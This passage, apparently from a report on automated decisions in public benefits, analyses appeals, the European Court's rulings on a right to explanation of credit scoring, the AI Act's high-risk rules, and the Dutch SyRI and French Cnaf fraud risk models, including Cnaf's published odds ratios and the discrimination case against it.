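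Reading the files would not correct that impression, because each contains only one person's details. Someone had to compare the installed software with the design to find the error in Arkansas, and ask about the records the state had thrown away to find the fault in Idaho. A hearing officer deciding how many hours one person needs can reach the right answer without doing either.

An agency can also restore one person's benefit and keep using the same method, as Australia did after losing hundreds of tribunal cases over Robodebt. The fault becomes visible when someone brings many cases together, as a class action did in Idaho and two organisations suing in the public interest did in South Africa. An agency could do some of this itself by sorting its lost appeals by medical condition or type of income. If people with cerebral palsy won their appeals far more often than others, the agency would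 know to check how its method assesses them.

### Does access to evidence win cases?

The plaintiffs in Idaho and Arkansas won after learning how the systems worked. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in fields including hiring, housing, policing and benefits. It recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence about the system, such as its inputs, outputs or logic, and whether they won a judgment, a substantial settlement or a formal finding. The table leaves out cases still under way.

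| Cases | Won with evidence about the system | Won without it |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 101 of 109 (93%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Government benefits | 20 of 20 | 1 of 3 |

The one success without evidence was in California, where public and political pressure made the state reverse mass lockouts of unemployment claimants.

Stewart does not claim that access caused the victories. Lawyers turn away cases they cannot prove, and people may drop a claim when the evidence shows no wrongdoing. Suppose judges order disclosure only in strong cases, and strong cases win 90 per cent of the time and weak ones 10 per cent, whether or not there is disclosure. Disclosure will appear to raise the success rate from 10 to 90 per cent while making no difference.

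The benefit cases are an especially poor basis for a causal claim because only three finished without access. If one of the two losses among them had been a win, a random sample would show a gap in win rates at least that large about one time in eight by chance. The list also mixes different kinds of dispute, including Britain's school exam grades, the Post Office's faulty accounting software and Indiana's lawsuit against its own contractor, IBM. It counts Robodebt as a victory with full access, although the Royal Commission published its evidence years after the government had abandoned the method. It counts a Dutch case the same way, although the court objected that the state had kept its risk model secret.

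The coding has problems too. One person did all of it. The number of finished cases without access is 11 in one table and 13 in another, and three lawsuits failed despite access according to the text but had no access according to the case list.

Stewart's proposal rests mainly on the principle that a claim should not fail because the claimant could not get the evidence. That argument does not require proof that access wins cases. People would have 30 days after a decision to request access, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their record to the model that decided their case. If a change that should not matter reversed the result, they would have grounds for an appeal. If the agency had not kept that version of the model, the presumption would favour the claimant. In fraud detection, licensed representatives would do the testing, because cheats might learn from the results.

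In Arkansas, such a test could have shown that the calculation left out diabetes problems, because removing them from a person's record would not have changed the hours of care. The test would have helped less in South Africa. Removing the funeral money from the record would only confirm that the deposit caused the refusal, which the applicant already knew. That applicant needs a hearing that accepts evidence from outside the system.

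Stewart also compared cases in which organisations had given detailed, partial or no explanations. In each group, challengers with access to evidence won between 92 and 94 per cent of the time. All four challengers who received a detailed explanation without access to evidence lost. Four cases are too few to show that explanations are useless, but they are consistent with researchers' finding that explanation methods give claimants little proof that a decision was wrong.

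### Checking notices against the law

Software that checks the notices themselves could examine every letter an agency sends, including those to people who never appeal. The system that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested on CalFresh cases starts by dividing the regulations into separate provisions. It picks out the terms that matter, such as "gross income" and "household", and matches them to a fixed vocabulary. A language model then writes each provision as a logical rule, for example:

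gross income > limit for household size → not eligible

If the solver finds that a notice contradicts these rules, it also returns a small set of provisions that cannot all hold if the notice is correct. When the researchers reversed the outcome of the San Diego case, the solver identified the rule on gross income.

It was better at detecting that something was wrong than at identifying the right provision. It scored 0.83 for citizenship cases but only 0.51 for income cases on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly included provisions, where 1 is perfect. More than one set of provisions can explain the same contradiction, so a lawyer still has to review the result. Every test case depended on a single provision, whereas real decisions often involve several rules and some discretion.

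Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla suggest that agencies could run the check before sending letters, and that lawyers and oversight bodies could use it afterwards. It might catch a notice that cites the wrong limit. But the language model has to translate someone's reading of the law, and how to read the law was the point in dispute in South Africa. A refusal over funeral money would pass if the rules define income as any money received, but fail under Twala's definition. If an agency wrote its own reading into the checker, letters based on that reading would pass as lawful.

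### Trust and the right to appeal

The promise of an appeal does not seem to reassure people who rely on benefits much. The Max Planck Institute's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a human decision after a longer wait, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of wrongful refusal. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to accept the AI. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

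The researchers told some of the British participants that they could appeal the AI's decisions to human administrators. This raised trust only slightly. Many participants preferred a human caseworker even if the AI was just as fast and accurate.

The appeal in the survey was hypothetical, so the result does not show how people feel after using a real one. Greater trust would not prove that an appeal works either, since people might feel reassured by a procedure that almost never changes a decision. South Africa's applicants had a formal right of appeal, but it did not let them explain where the money in their accounts had come from.

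## The European right to an explanation after the Dun and Bradstreet ruling

Participants in Idaho's disability programme saw the formula behind their budgets only after they sued the state. In the European Union, people can ask for an explanation of an automated decision about them without first going to court. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. In a dispute over a mobile phone contract, the EU's highest court set out what the explanation must contain.

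### A contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU, concerns a customer identified only as CK. An Austrian mobile operator refused CK a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already given her, which was a score and a statement that certain social and demographic data had been weighted equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let CK understand how the score was calculated. The decision became final, but the company supplied nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it,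 concluded that the company had already done enough.

CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which saw clear signs that the company's account was false. The information sent to CK, including the score, made her look like a very good credit risk, but the operator had refused her based on an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

A court-appointed expert listed what CK would need, including the personal data used, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

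An invented example shows why other people's scores matter. Suppose a company awards points for age and for address, and combines them as

score = w × address points + (1 − w) × age points

It tells customers that the two count equally, so w should be 0.5. In fact it uses 0.7.

| Customer | Age points | Address points | Score if both count equally | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
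| B | 80 | 20 | 50 | 38 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 50 | 62 |

Customer A could not detect the false weight even with the formula and all their own values, because A's score is 80 whatever the weight is. The scores of B and C show that the weight is false.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR guarantees people a way to check the accuracy of the information they are given. It pointed out that without one, any company could give incorrect information and the right to an explanation would be useless.

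### What the Court required

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. The Court reasoned that the purpose of the right is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, and that they cannot do either properly unless they understand the reasons for it.

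A complex formula does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A printout of the 500 trees in Rotterdam's model would have been accurate, but Sara could not have used it to object. The Court also held that complexity does not release an organisation from the duty to explain. It did not forbid complicated models, but a city that can't explain its model both briefly and accurately may have to choose a simpler one to comply.

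For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The Court offered this counterfactual explanation as one acceptable method but did not require it, or say which changes an organisation should report. The invented city could tell the shift worker that a regular income would have lowered the score to 0.3, or that staying in the same flat would have. Both statements are true, but only the one about the move would lead the worker to check the address record.

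People can check that record without relying on the explanation. The Court pointed out that the GDPR separately entitles people to see their personal data and check that it is correct. This includes data an organisation has generated itself, so CK could ask for the credit profile the operator had relied on. If that profile differed from what the company had told her, the company had to explain how it had reached the actual result.

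### Trade secrets and secrecy about fraud

An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Because this must be done case by case, the Court ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Weighing the interests may lead to partial disclosure, but it should not leave the person with no information at all.

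This arrangement could also work for the expert's list of scores. A judge could compare the results for B and C without showing CK their details.

Benefit offices more often want to keep their fraud indicators secret so that fraudsters cannot learn to avoid them. EU law defines a trade secret as information that has commercial value because it is secret. That might describe a contractor's software, but hardly a city's own list of indicators. The GDPR lets legislation restrict people's rights under it in order to protect other interests, including social security and official inspections. Such a restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the legislation must set out its scope and the safeguards against abuse. An office that wants to withhold its indicators therefore needs a basis in legislation.

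### Why a credit case binds a benefit office

The right that CK used applies against any "controller", the GDPR's term for an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. This includes benefit offices as well as credit agencies. The Court of Justice left CK's own case for the court in Vienna to decide. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) explains that the Court's interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. The interpretation does not bind courts in Britain, which has its own data law.

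Three articles of the GDPR require a controller, here the welfare office, to give claimants information at different times. Article 13 applies when the office collects data from the claimant, for example on an application form. Article 14 applies when it gets data from somewhere else, such as the tax authority. Article 15 applies when the claimant asks. If the office makes automated decisions, all three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the claimant. When someone fills in a form, there is usually no score yet, so the office can only describe the system in general. A claimant who asks under Article 15 after a decision can get an account of their own result.

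Article 22 determines which decisions the right to an explanation covers. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or legislation authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. A benefit office will normally have to rely on the third exception, since claimants have no contract with it and can't freely refuse consent if they need the money.

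### When a score is itself the decision

In the dispute that led to the Court of Justice of the EU's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculates scores and that its clients make the decisions. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order SCHUFA to disclose more.

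The Court of Justice applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because the score played "a determining role" in whether OQ got credit, calculating it was itself a decision under Article 22.

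A narrower reading would have left OQ without an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA could have said it had made no decision and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Legislation that authorises automated decisions must at least let people put their view to a human and challenge the result. It must also require sound statistical methods and measures to correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. A parliament cannot authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's general rules, such as those on accuracy and on collecting no more data than necessary.

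### Does a fraud flag count?

Neither judgment concerned a score that only selects people for investigation. An authority can point out that such a score affects the final result much less directly than SCHUFA's did.

| Score | Outcome after a bad score | How often |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA's credit score | Bank refused the loan | Almost always |
| Dutch childcare and rent benefit model | Officials reduced or stopped the benefit | 60–70% of cases |
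| Rotterdam's pilot | City ended the benefit or reclaimed money | About 40% of checks |

In Rotterdam, officials did not change the benefits of most people with high scores, so the score did not determine who lost money. An official who examines payslips and applies the income limit makes a decision separate from the selection. If the GDPR treated every selection as a decision, an authority might need special legislation before it could use software to choose which files to read first.

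But the flag does determine which claims go to an official. In the invented city, every claim that scores above 0.5 is sent to one without a human choosing it. If the investigation itself significantly affects the claimant, it does not matter that the claimant keeps the benefit. The months-long investigation of Pepita Ceelie in Rotterdam could well meet that test.

The GDPR's introductory text offers some support for this view. It says a decision "may include a measure", and it lists monitoring for fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which legislation may authorise automated decisions. Such monitoring would not need authorisation if Article 22 never applied to it. However, the passage may refer only to software that refuses a claim outright, and introductory text helps interpret the law but does not create duties of its own.

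The gap in legal protection that worried the Court in SCHUFA's case can also arise within a single welfare office. Unlike OQ's lender, the office has all the information about its model. But it could say that the model's flag was only a preparatory step and that an official made the decision. Neither the flag nor the official's decision would then count as a solely automated decision with significant effects, so the claimant could not demand the logic behind the score.

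There is a good argument that a flag is covered if it automatically stops payment or always leads to an intrusive investigation. A flag that leads to a request for one document is probably not covered. For cases in between, coverage depends on how much the investigation burdens people and whether anyone seriously reviews the selection before the investigation begins.

Whether a risk score counts as a decision also affects which data an office may use. Article 22 restricts automated decisions that use sensitive categories of data, including health and ethnic origin. Oran's history of depression had contributed to his risk score in Rotterdam. If that score had counted as a decision, the city would have needed Oran's explicit consent or legislation that met the GDPR's test of substantial public interest. Gender is not among these categories, so this rule would not have helped Sara.

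A claimant whose flag falls outside Article 22 can still request their personal data, including the score, unless legislation restricts access. The shift worker could find the neighbour's change of address in that data, but not how much it had affected the result.

### The AI Act's rules for benefit systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the software itself. It treats as high-risk the use of AI by public authorities, or on their behalf, to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. An income test like CalFresh's would fall outside it, and so would Robodebt's division by 26, despite the harm it did.

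Two features of the Act make it likely that a welfare risk model is high-risk. A listed system is normally exempt from the high-risk rules if it only prepares for a human assessment, but not if it profiles people, as a personal risk score does. The entry on credit scoring also makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, but the entry on benefits does not. These features do not settle whether choosing whom to check amounts to evaluating eligibility, and an authority could argue that a fraud model only does the former.

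The developer of a high-risk benefit system must register it in an EU database, most of which is public, and an authority that uses the system must register its use. Before first using it, the authority must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment covers how and how often the authority will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do them, and how staff will oversee it. The authority must also set out what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to a national regulator, and a summary goes into the database.

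Under these duties, people in Rotterdam would have learned that the city was using a model years before reporters obtained it. Ceelie would not have learned from them why her own score was high. Article 86 covers individual cases by giving people a right to an explanation from the authority that used the system.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Rests solely on automated processing | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a human decides |
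| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What the explanation covers | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 is therefore useful where an official makes the final decision. But if an official reduces the shift worker's benefit after comparing payslips with declared earnings, the office could say that it based the reduction on the payslips, not the score. The worker's better argument is that the office based its decision to investigate on the score. As with Article 22, this argument works only if the investigation had a significant effect on the worker.

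Article 86 also requires less detail about the model. The office might satisfy it by explaining that software had selected the claim and that an official had then found excess income in May, without revealing that the move had mattered. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it does not replace the fuller explanation that CK won.

### Which rules apply now, and which may change

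The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers adopted an amendment on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The amendment came into force six days before the August date and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act will not yet require an authority that starts using a risk model in early 2027 to register it or assess its effect on rights. The 2024 version of the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use.

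The delay's effect on Article 86 is less clear. The European Commission proposed delaying the parts of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set out the duties of developers and users, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Under that wording, a claimant could argue that the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, while an authority could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

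The GDPR already applies in full, but the Commission proposed changing it on 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of situations in which they are permitted. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

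Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much the proposal would change. Bird & Bird's *the data omnibus* calls it a "minor flexing" of the rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The wording could matter in court, because the SCHUFA ruling treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

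Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have resisted part of the change. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the new structure for Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again describes the article as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It keeps the change to the contract exception, but that change would make little difference to benefit claimants.

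The June draft's changes to requests for personal data could affect claimants more. Organisations could refuse or charge for requests that they can show to be abusive, such as those intended to harm court proceedings or burden public authorities. A claimant who asks for a risk score to prepare an appeal is using the right for its proper purpose, but an overworked office might consider the request abusive. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes a similar test in the position that governments later agreed. An organisation would have to demonstrate an abusive intention, for example by showing that someone sent many near-identical requests solely to cause harm.

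The governments agreed on that position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) notes that negotiations can begin only after that. Until a final text takes effect, the present Article 22 and the Court's reading of it remain the law.

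### Faithful, or only easy to understand?

The office's explanation must be in clear language that the claimant understands, but it must also describe what the office "actually applied". The Court held that the right covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles. Four possible answers to the shift worker show how these requirements work together, assuming that the flag counts as an automated decision.

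| What the office sends | Can the worker understand it? | Does it describe what happened? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's code | No | Yes |
| "Your form arrived late" | Yes | No |
| "Your income was irregular" | Yes | Only in part |
| "With a regular income, or without a recent move, your score would have been 0.3, below our threshold of 0.5" | Yes | Yes |

Only the last answer clearly meets the standard. The letter about irregular income is incomplete because it omits the move. The law therefore requires an explanation to be faithful as well as understandable.

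The Court did not say how faithful an explanation must be. A concise explanation of a model with 315 inputs must leave most of them out, and the Court gave no test for deciding which are relevant. SHAP or LIME could pick out a few, but their results depend partly on settings the office chooses. Rerunning the real model with changed data gives safer evidence, because a court can repeat the test. If a language model made the decision, its stated reasons would be weak evidence of how it reached that decision.

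The Court also did not give people the means to check an explanation themselves. It did not adopt the Vienna expert's list as a minimum. CK noticed that something was wrong only because the company's account contradicted the refusal. A false account that fitted the result, like the one given to customer A, would have raised no suspicion.

A data protection authority or a court may therefore have to do the checking instead. The authority can demand all the information it needs from a controller, and its staff have a duty of secrecy, so an office can't refuse on the ground that the indicators might leak. The authority could run the model on altered records or compare many people's scores, as the Rotterdam reporters did. If it declines to act, as the commissioner in Hesse did, the person can ask a court to review that decision in full. A court can also appoint an expert, as the Vienna court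 did.

More than five years passed between an Austrian court first finding in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's ruling, and the case still had to return to the court in Vienna. People who rely on a benefit for their rent can't wait that long. They will usually do better to ask for their data at once and appeal on any errors they find, while the dispute about the model continues.

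## Secret and published risk models in the Netherlands and France

In the Austrian credit case, a court-appointed expert could at least say what CK needed to check her score. The Dutch government withheld so much about a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) that the judges ruling on it could not establish what kind of system it was.

### A model the court could not examine

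SyRI linked records from different public bodies to find people who might be breaking the rules on benefits, taxes or employment. Its legal basis took effect in 2014 and covered 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and education. A group of authorities, such as a city and the tax office, would ask the social affairs ministry to run a project, often in particular neighbourhoods. An intermediary replaced people's names with codes, linked the records and compared them with a risk model. It sent the matches to the ministry, whose analysts decided which people to report as worth investigating. The law did not require the authorities to tell people that they had been reported.

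The state kept the risk model, its indicators and its thresholds secret, arguing that people who knew what the system looked for could change their behaviour to avoid detection. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

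The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but it had to weigh that aim against the intrusion into people's lives. The claimants described SyRI as large-scale profiling that could involve self-learning software. The state replied that SyRI only compared existing records. The court could not tell who was right, because the state had given it no information to verify this account. The people in the reports could not check how SyRI had picked them either. The court also saw a risk of discrimination, since the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts" and outsiders could not test whether the model treated poverty or a migrant background as a sign of fraud.

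The EU's highest court later set out a procedure for trade secrets that would have let a judge read the SyRI model in private and test the state's description of it, although residents would still have had to rely on the judge. The state did not appeal the SyRI ruling, which ended the system but did not forbid risk models in general. Rotterdam kept using its own until 2021.

### French disclosure law and its exception for fraud

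In France, the source code of a program that a public body uses is an administrative document, and anyone can ask for it without giving a reason. The 2016 Law for a Digital Republic also requires a public body that bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm to say so in the decision. If the person asks, the body must explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used, and which parameters and weights it applied to that person's case. Larger bodies must also publish the main rules of these algorithms online. But a public body can withhold information whose release would hamper the detection or prevention of offences.

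The national family benefits fund, Cnaf, relied on this exception. It oversees the local offices, known as Caf, that pay family, housing and income benefits to 13.8 million households, and it uses a risk model to help choose which households to check. In 2022 the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked for every input to the model, with its thresholds and weight. Cnaf refused, saying that publication would undermine its work against fraud. Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* reports that in December 2022 CADA, the commission that gives opinions on such refusals, agreed that Cnaf could withhold the model in use but not the older versions. In 2023 Cnaf handed over two old versions after blacking out the criteria it still used. La Quadrature ran invented households through the old code and found that scores rose as signs of poverty accumulated.

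That told people little about the 2018 model that was then scoring them. On 15 January 2026, Cnaf published the source code of that model's replacement. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, Cnaf was still arguing in court to keep the code secret.

Cnaf has also disclosed the inputs and weights of the 2018 model, which it used from late 2019 until January 2026. Cnaf's *Modèle DMDE 2018* shows that a legal dispute in the past year multiplied a household's odds of a large overpayment by 3.3, at least two undelivered letters by 1.8, and a nationality from outside the EU by 1.6. In 2021, a non-EU family that Cnaf checked could not have learned from the fund that its nationality had raised its risk score.

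### Forecasting a large overpayment

The replacement is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact about a household a fixed weight. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) says the fund chose this type of model because people can read it. The formula estimates the chance that a household has received at least €600 too much over at least six months, whether through fraud or an honest mistake.

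Cnaf fitted the weights to 12,000 files from its yearly random checks, covering October 2021 to March 2023. About 18 per cent of these files contained such an overpayment. Rotterdam had trained its model partly on tips and themed investigations, which can make a group look risky only because officials checked it more selectively. Random checks avoid this problem. Cnaf also keeps the weights fixed for several years, so the results of its own targeted checks do not feed back into the model.

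The designers left out gender, address, nationality, and earlier checks and disputes. They also left out almost all data on behaviour, such as how often someone logs in or telephones. They kept a sensitive input only if benefit law could explain its link to overpayments. A child's age passed this test because some benefits stop when the child reaches a certain age. Disability benefits also passed, but the designers later dropped this input for statistical reasons.

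There are in fact two formulas, because France changed how people report income. Since March 2025 (October 2024 in five areas), the quarterly income declarations have come pre-filled with data from employers and benefit agencies. An older formula with 17 inputs covers the months before the change, and a newer one with 11 inputs covers the months after it. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026*, another edition of the same note, shows how they combine:

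score = (P₁ × older score + P₂ × newer score) ÷ months on file, up to 24

P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of months before and after the change. For a household in most of France with a full record, a score calculated on 1 December 2026 counts 3 months for the older formula and 21 for the newer one. The older formula drops out in March 2027.

The size of the model's role depends on which checks one counts. The figures below are for 2024, when Cnaf was still using the 2018 model.

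| Type of check | Number | Share chosen with the model |
|---|---|---|
| All checks, mostly automatic data matching | 31.5 million | Under 1% |
| Checks by staff, on documents or in person | 2.5 million | 6.5% |
| Checks in person, such as home visits | 91,000 | 46% |

Cnaf uses the first two figures in its press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), to argue that the model plays a minor part, but its part in the most intrusive checks is far from minor. The third figure is uncertain because Cnaf also reports that a third of the 166,000 checks chosen with the model took place in person, which would be about 55,000, or 61 per cent of all in-person checks.

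### Scoring one household

Cnaf publishes the weights as odds ratios. The odds of an overpayment are the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there is not, and the odds ratio is the number by which a fact multiplies them. For the newer formula,

p ÷ (1 − p) = b × r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₁

where p is the risk score, b is the odds for a household with the reference value on every input, and each r is the odds ratio for one input.

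In an invented example, a single parent lives with two children aged 8 and 11. The parent earns 80 per cent of the minimum wage and receives €700 a month in benefits, including €200 of *prime d'activité*, a top-up for people in low-paid work. The parent's entitlement to RSA, France's minimum income benefit, has changed once in the past two years.

| Input | Value on file | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
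| Adults' work situation | No partner | 1 |
| Average benefits | €700 a month | 1.8 |
| *Prime d'activité* | €200 a month | 2.0 |
| Income | 0.8 of the minimum wage | 1 |
| Changes in RSA entitlement | One | 1.5 |
| The other six inputs | None applies | 1 |
| All together | | 5.4 |

The parent's odds are 5.4 times those of a household with no *prime d'activité*, less than €200 a month in benefits and no change in RSA entitlement. The parent's odds are about 17 times those of a working couple who earn over twice the minimum wage and receive €150 a month in benefits, because having two jobs multiplies the couple's odds by 0.8 and their high income multiplies them by 0.4.

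The parent's odds of having been overpaid are 5.4 times as high, but the probability rises by a smaller factor. Cnaf's note does not give b, but suppose a reference household has a 5 per cent chance of an overpayment. Its odds are 5 ÷ 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 5.4 gives odds of 0.284, or a probability of 22 per cent, which is about 4.4 times as high. Cnaf itself confuses the two in its table for the 2018 model, where it reads an odds ratio of 1.6 as a probability 1.6 times as high. An explanation to a claimant that made this mistake would exaggerate the effect of every fact that raises the score.

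An input's name can be misleading even when its weight is readable. The older formula has an input for child or spousal maintenance that multiplies the odds by 1.9 whether the household declared receiving some or none. Only households to which the question did not apply get a ratio of 1. The input therefore seems to mark people who have to file the quarterly declaration for RSA or *prime d'activité*. If Cnaf told the parent that "maintenance payments" had raised the score, the parent might look for an error in payments they never received.

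### Errors, or poverty?

Critics object most to the weights on benefits for people with low incomes. In the random checks, households that received these benefits did have more large overpayments.

| Average over 12 months | Share with a large overpayment | Odds ratio, older formula | Odds ratio, newer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No *prime d'activité* | 11% | 1 | 1 |
| *Prime d'activité* above €250 | 42% | 2.7 | 2.6 |
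| No RSA | 15% | 1 | Not used |
| RSA above €560 | 37% | 1.8 | Not used |

Cnaf's explanation is that people must declare their income for these benefits every three months, under rules that are easy to misunderstand. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports the fund as saying that without these inputs the model could not detect the situations in which errors are most common. The fund's note adds that households with no income score lower than those with small and changing incomes, and that random selection would check the households with no income more often.

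The random sample makes this a stronger case than Rotterdam had, but pre-filled declarations should have weakened it. Cnaf (2026) reports that after a year people were accepting 96 per cent of the pre-filled declarations without asking for changes. The newer formula no longer uses the amount of RSA, yet the weight on a large *prime d'activité* has hardly changed. That may be because this input now stands in for some of those that Cnaf removed. Cnaf also had to build the newer formula from files that predate the reform, by estimating which errors pre-filling would prevent.

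The €600 target also contributes to the pattern. Suppose two households have both received a fifth too much for a year. One gets €150 a month, so its excess is €360, which is too small to count. The other gets €700 a month, so its excess is €1,680, which counts. The errors are proportionally equal, but a model trained on this target will rate people who receive more as riskier. Cnaf acknowledges this mechanical link between benefit amount and risk. The target makes sense for an office that wants to correct the largest sums with limited staff, but it is not a neutral measure of who makes mistakes.

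Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) reports a meeting where members of the fund's ethics committee examined what this means for lone parents. The first figure below is derived from the others, which Cnaf gave the members.

| Group | Share who are lone-parent families |
|---|---|
| All households | About 16% |
| Households with a large overpayment | 27% |
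| Top 5% of scores, newer formula | 40% |
| Top 5% of scores, older formula | 43% |
| Top 1% of scores, 2018 model | 49% |

Lone parents make up a much larger share of the top scores than of the overpayments. This can happen even if every estimate is right. About 31 per cent of lone parents had a large overpayment, against roughly 16 per cent of other households. A model that used only this difference would rank every lone parent above everyone else, so the top 5 per cent would all be lone parents. Their share of the households checked falls as an office works further down the list. Cnaf expects to carry out more checks with the model than before, which would spread checks across a wider range of households but also subject more people to them.

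Critics cannot check the weights because Cnaf has not released the training data. According to Clubic, La Quadrature compares this to having a recipe without the ingredients. The 12,000 files contain intimate details about families, which is a good reason not to put them online. France's public audit court examines whether the sample is representative, but as in Amsterdam, the officials' judgements in those files could be biased even if it is. Outside researchers could test for such bias under a duty of confidentiality.

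### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, 15 organisations led by La Quadrature asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. Ten more joined in January 2026. French law forbids discrimination on grounds that include sex, nationality, family situation and economic vulnerability. An authority may still use such a criterion if the aim is legitimate and the means are necessary and appropriate.

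The claimants allege direct discrimination because several inputs that raise the score describe poverty or family life. Cnaf answers that it needs these facts to calculate benefits. The claimants reply that a family's size can be essential for calculating its benefits and still be an unfair reason to check the family. This reply is persuasive on this point, since Cnaf must justify each use separately. Cnaf's best justification for the checks is the error rates in the random sample.

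They also allege indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. Their main evidence is an internal Cnaf study from October 2025, which compared recipients in the top 5 per cent of scores with all recipients in 2024. The claimants say that single mothers, unemployed people, recipients of low-income benefits and non-EU nationals were each overrepresented in the top group under both the old and new models. The new model has no input for gender or nationality, so other inputs must produce the difference.

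Cnaf disputes that its own study is reliable or significant evidence of discrimination. One possible weakness is that high scorers are not the same group as the people officials check. The claimants calculate that checks chosen with the model reached about 1.9 per cent of households in 2021, so nearly all of these would fall within the top 5 per cent of scores. The figures for lone parents suggest that the imbalance grows nearer the top. But this evidence does not show whether the checks were unjustified, because a group with higher scores may also have more overpayments.

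The Defender of Rights, an independent public ombudsman, sided with the claimants in an opinion to the court in October 2025. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* quotes the Defender's view that a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems established" because of excessive checks on the poorest. Such a presumption leaves Cnaf to prove that its practice is justified. The opinion was issued before the new model was introduced, and the claimants now ask the court to rule on that model too if their challenge to the old one fails.

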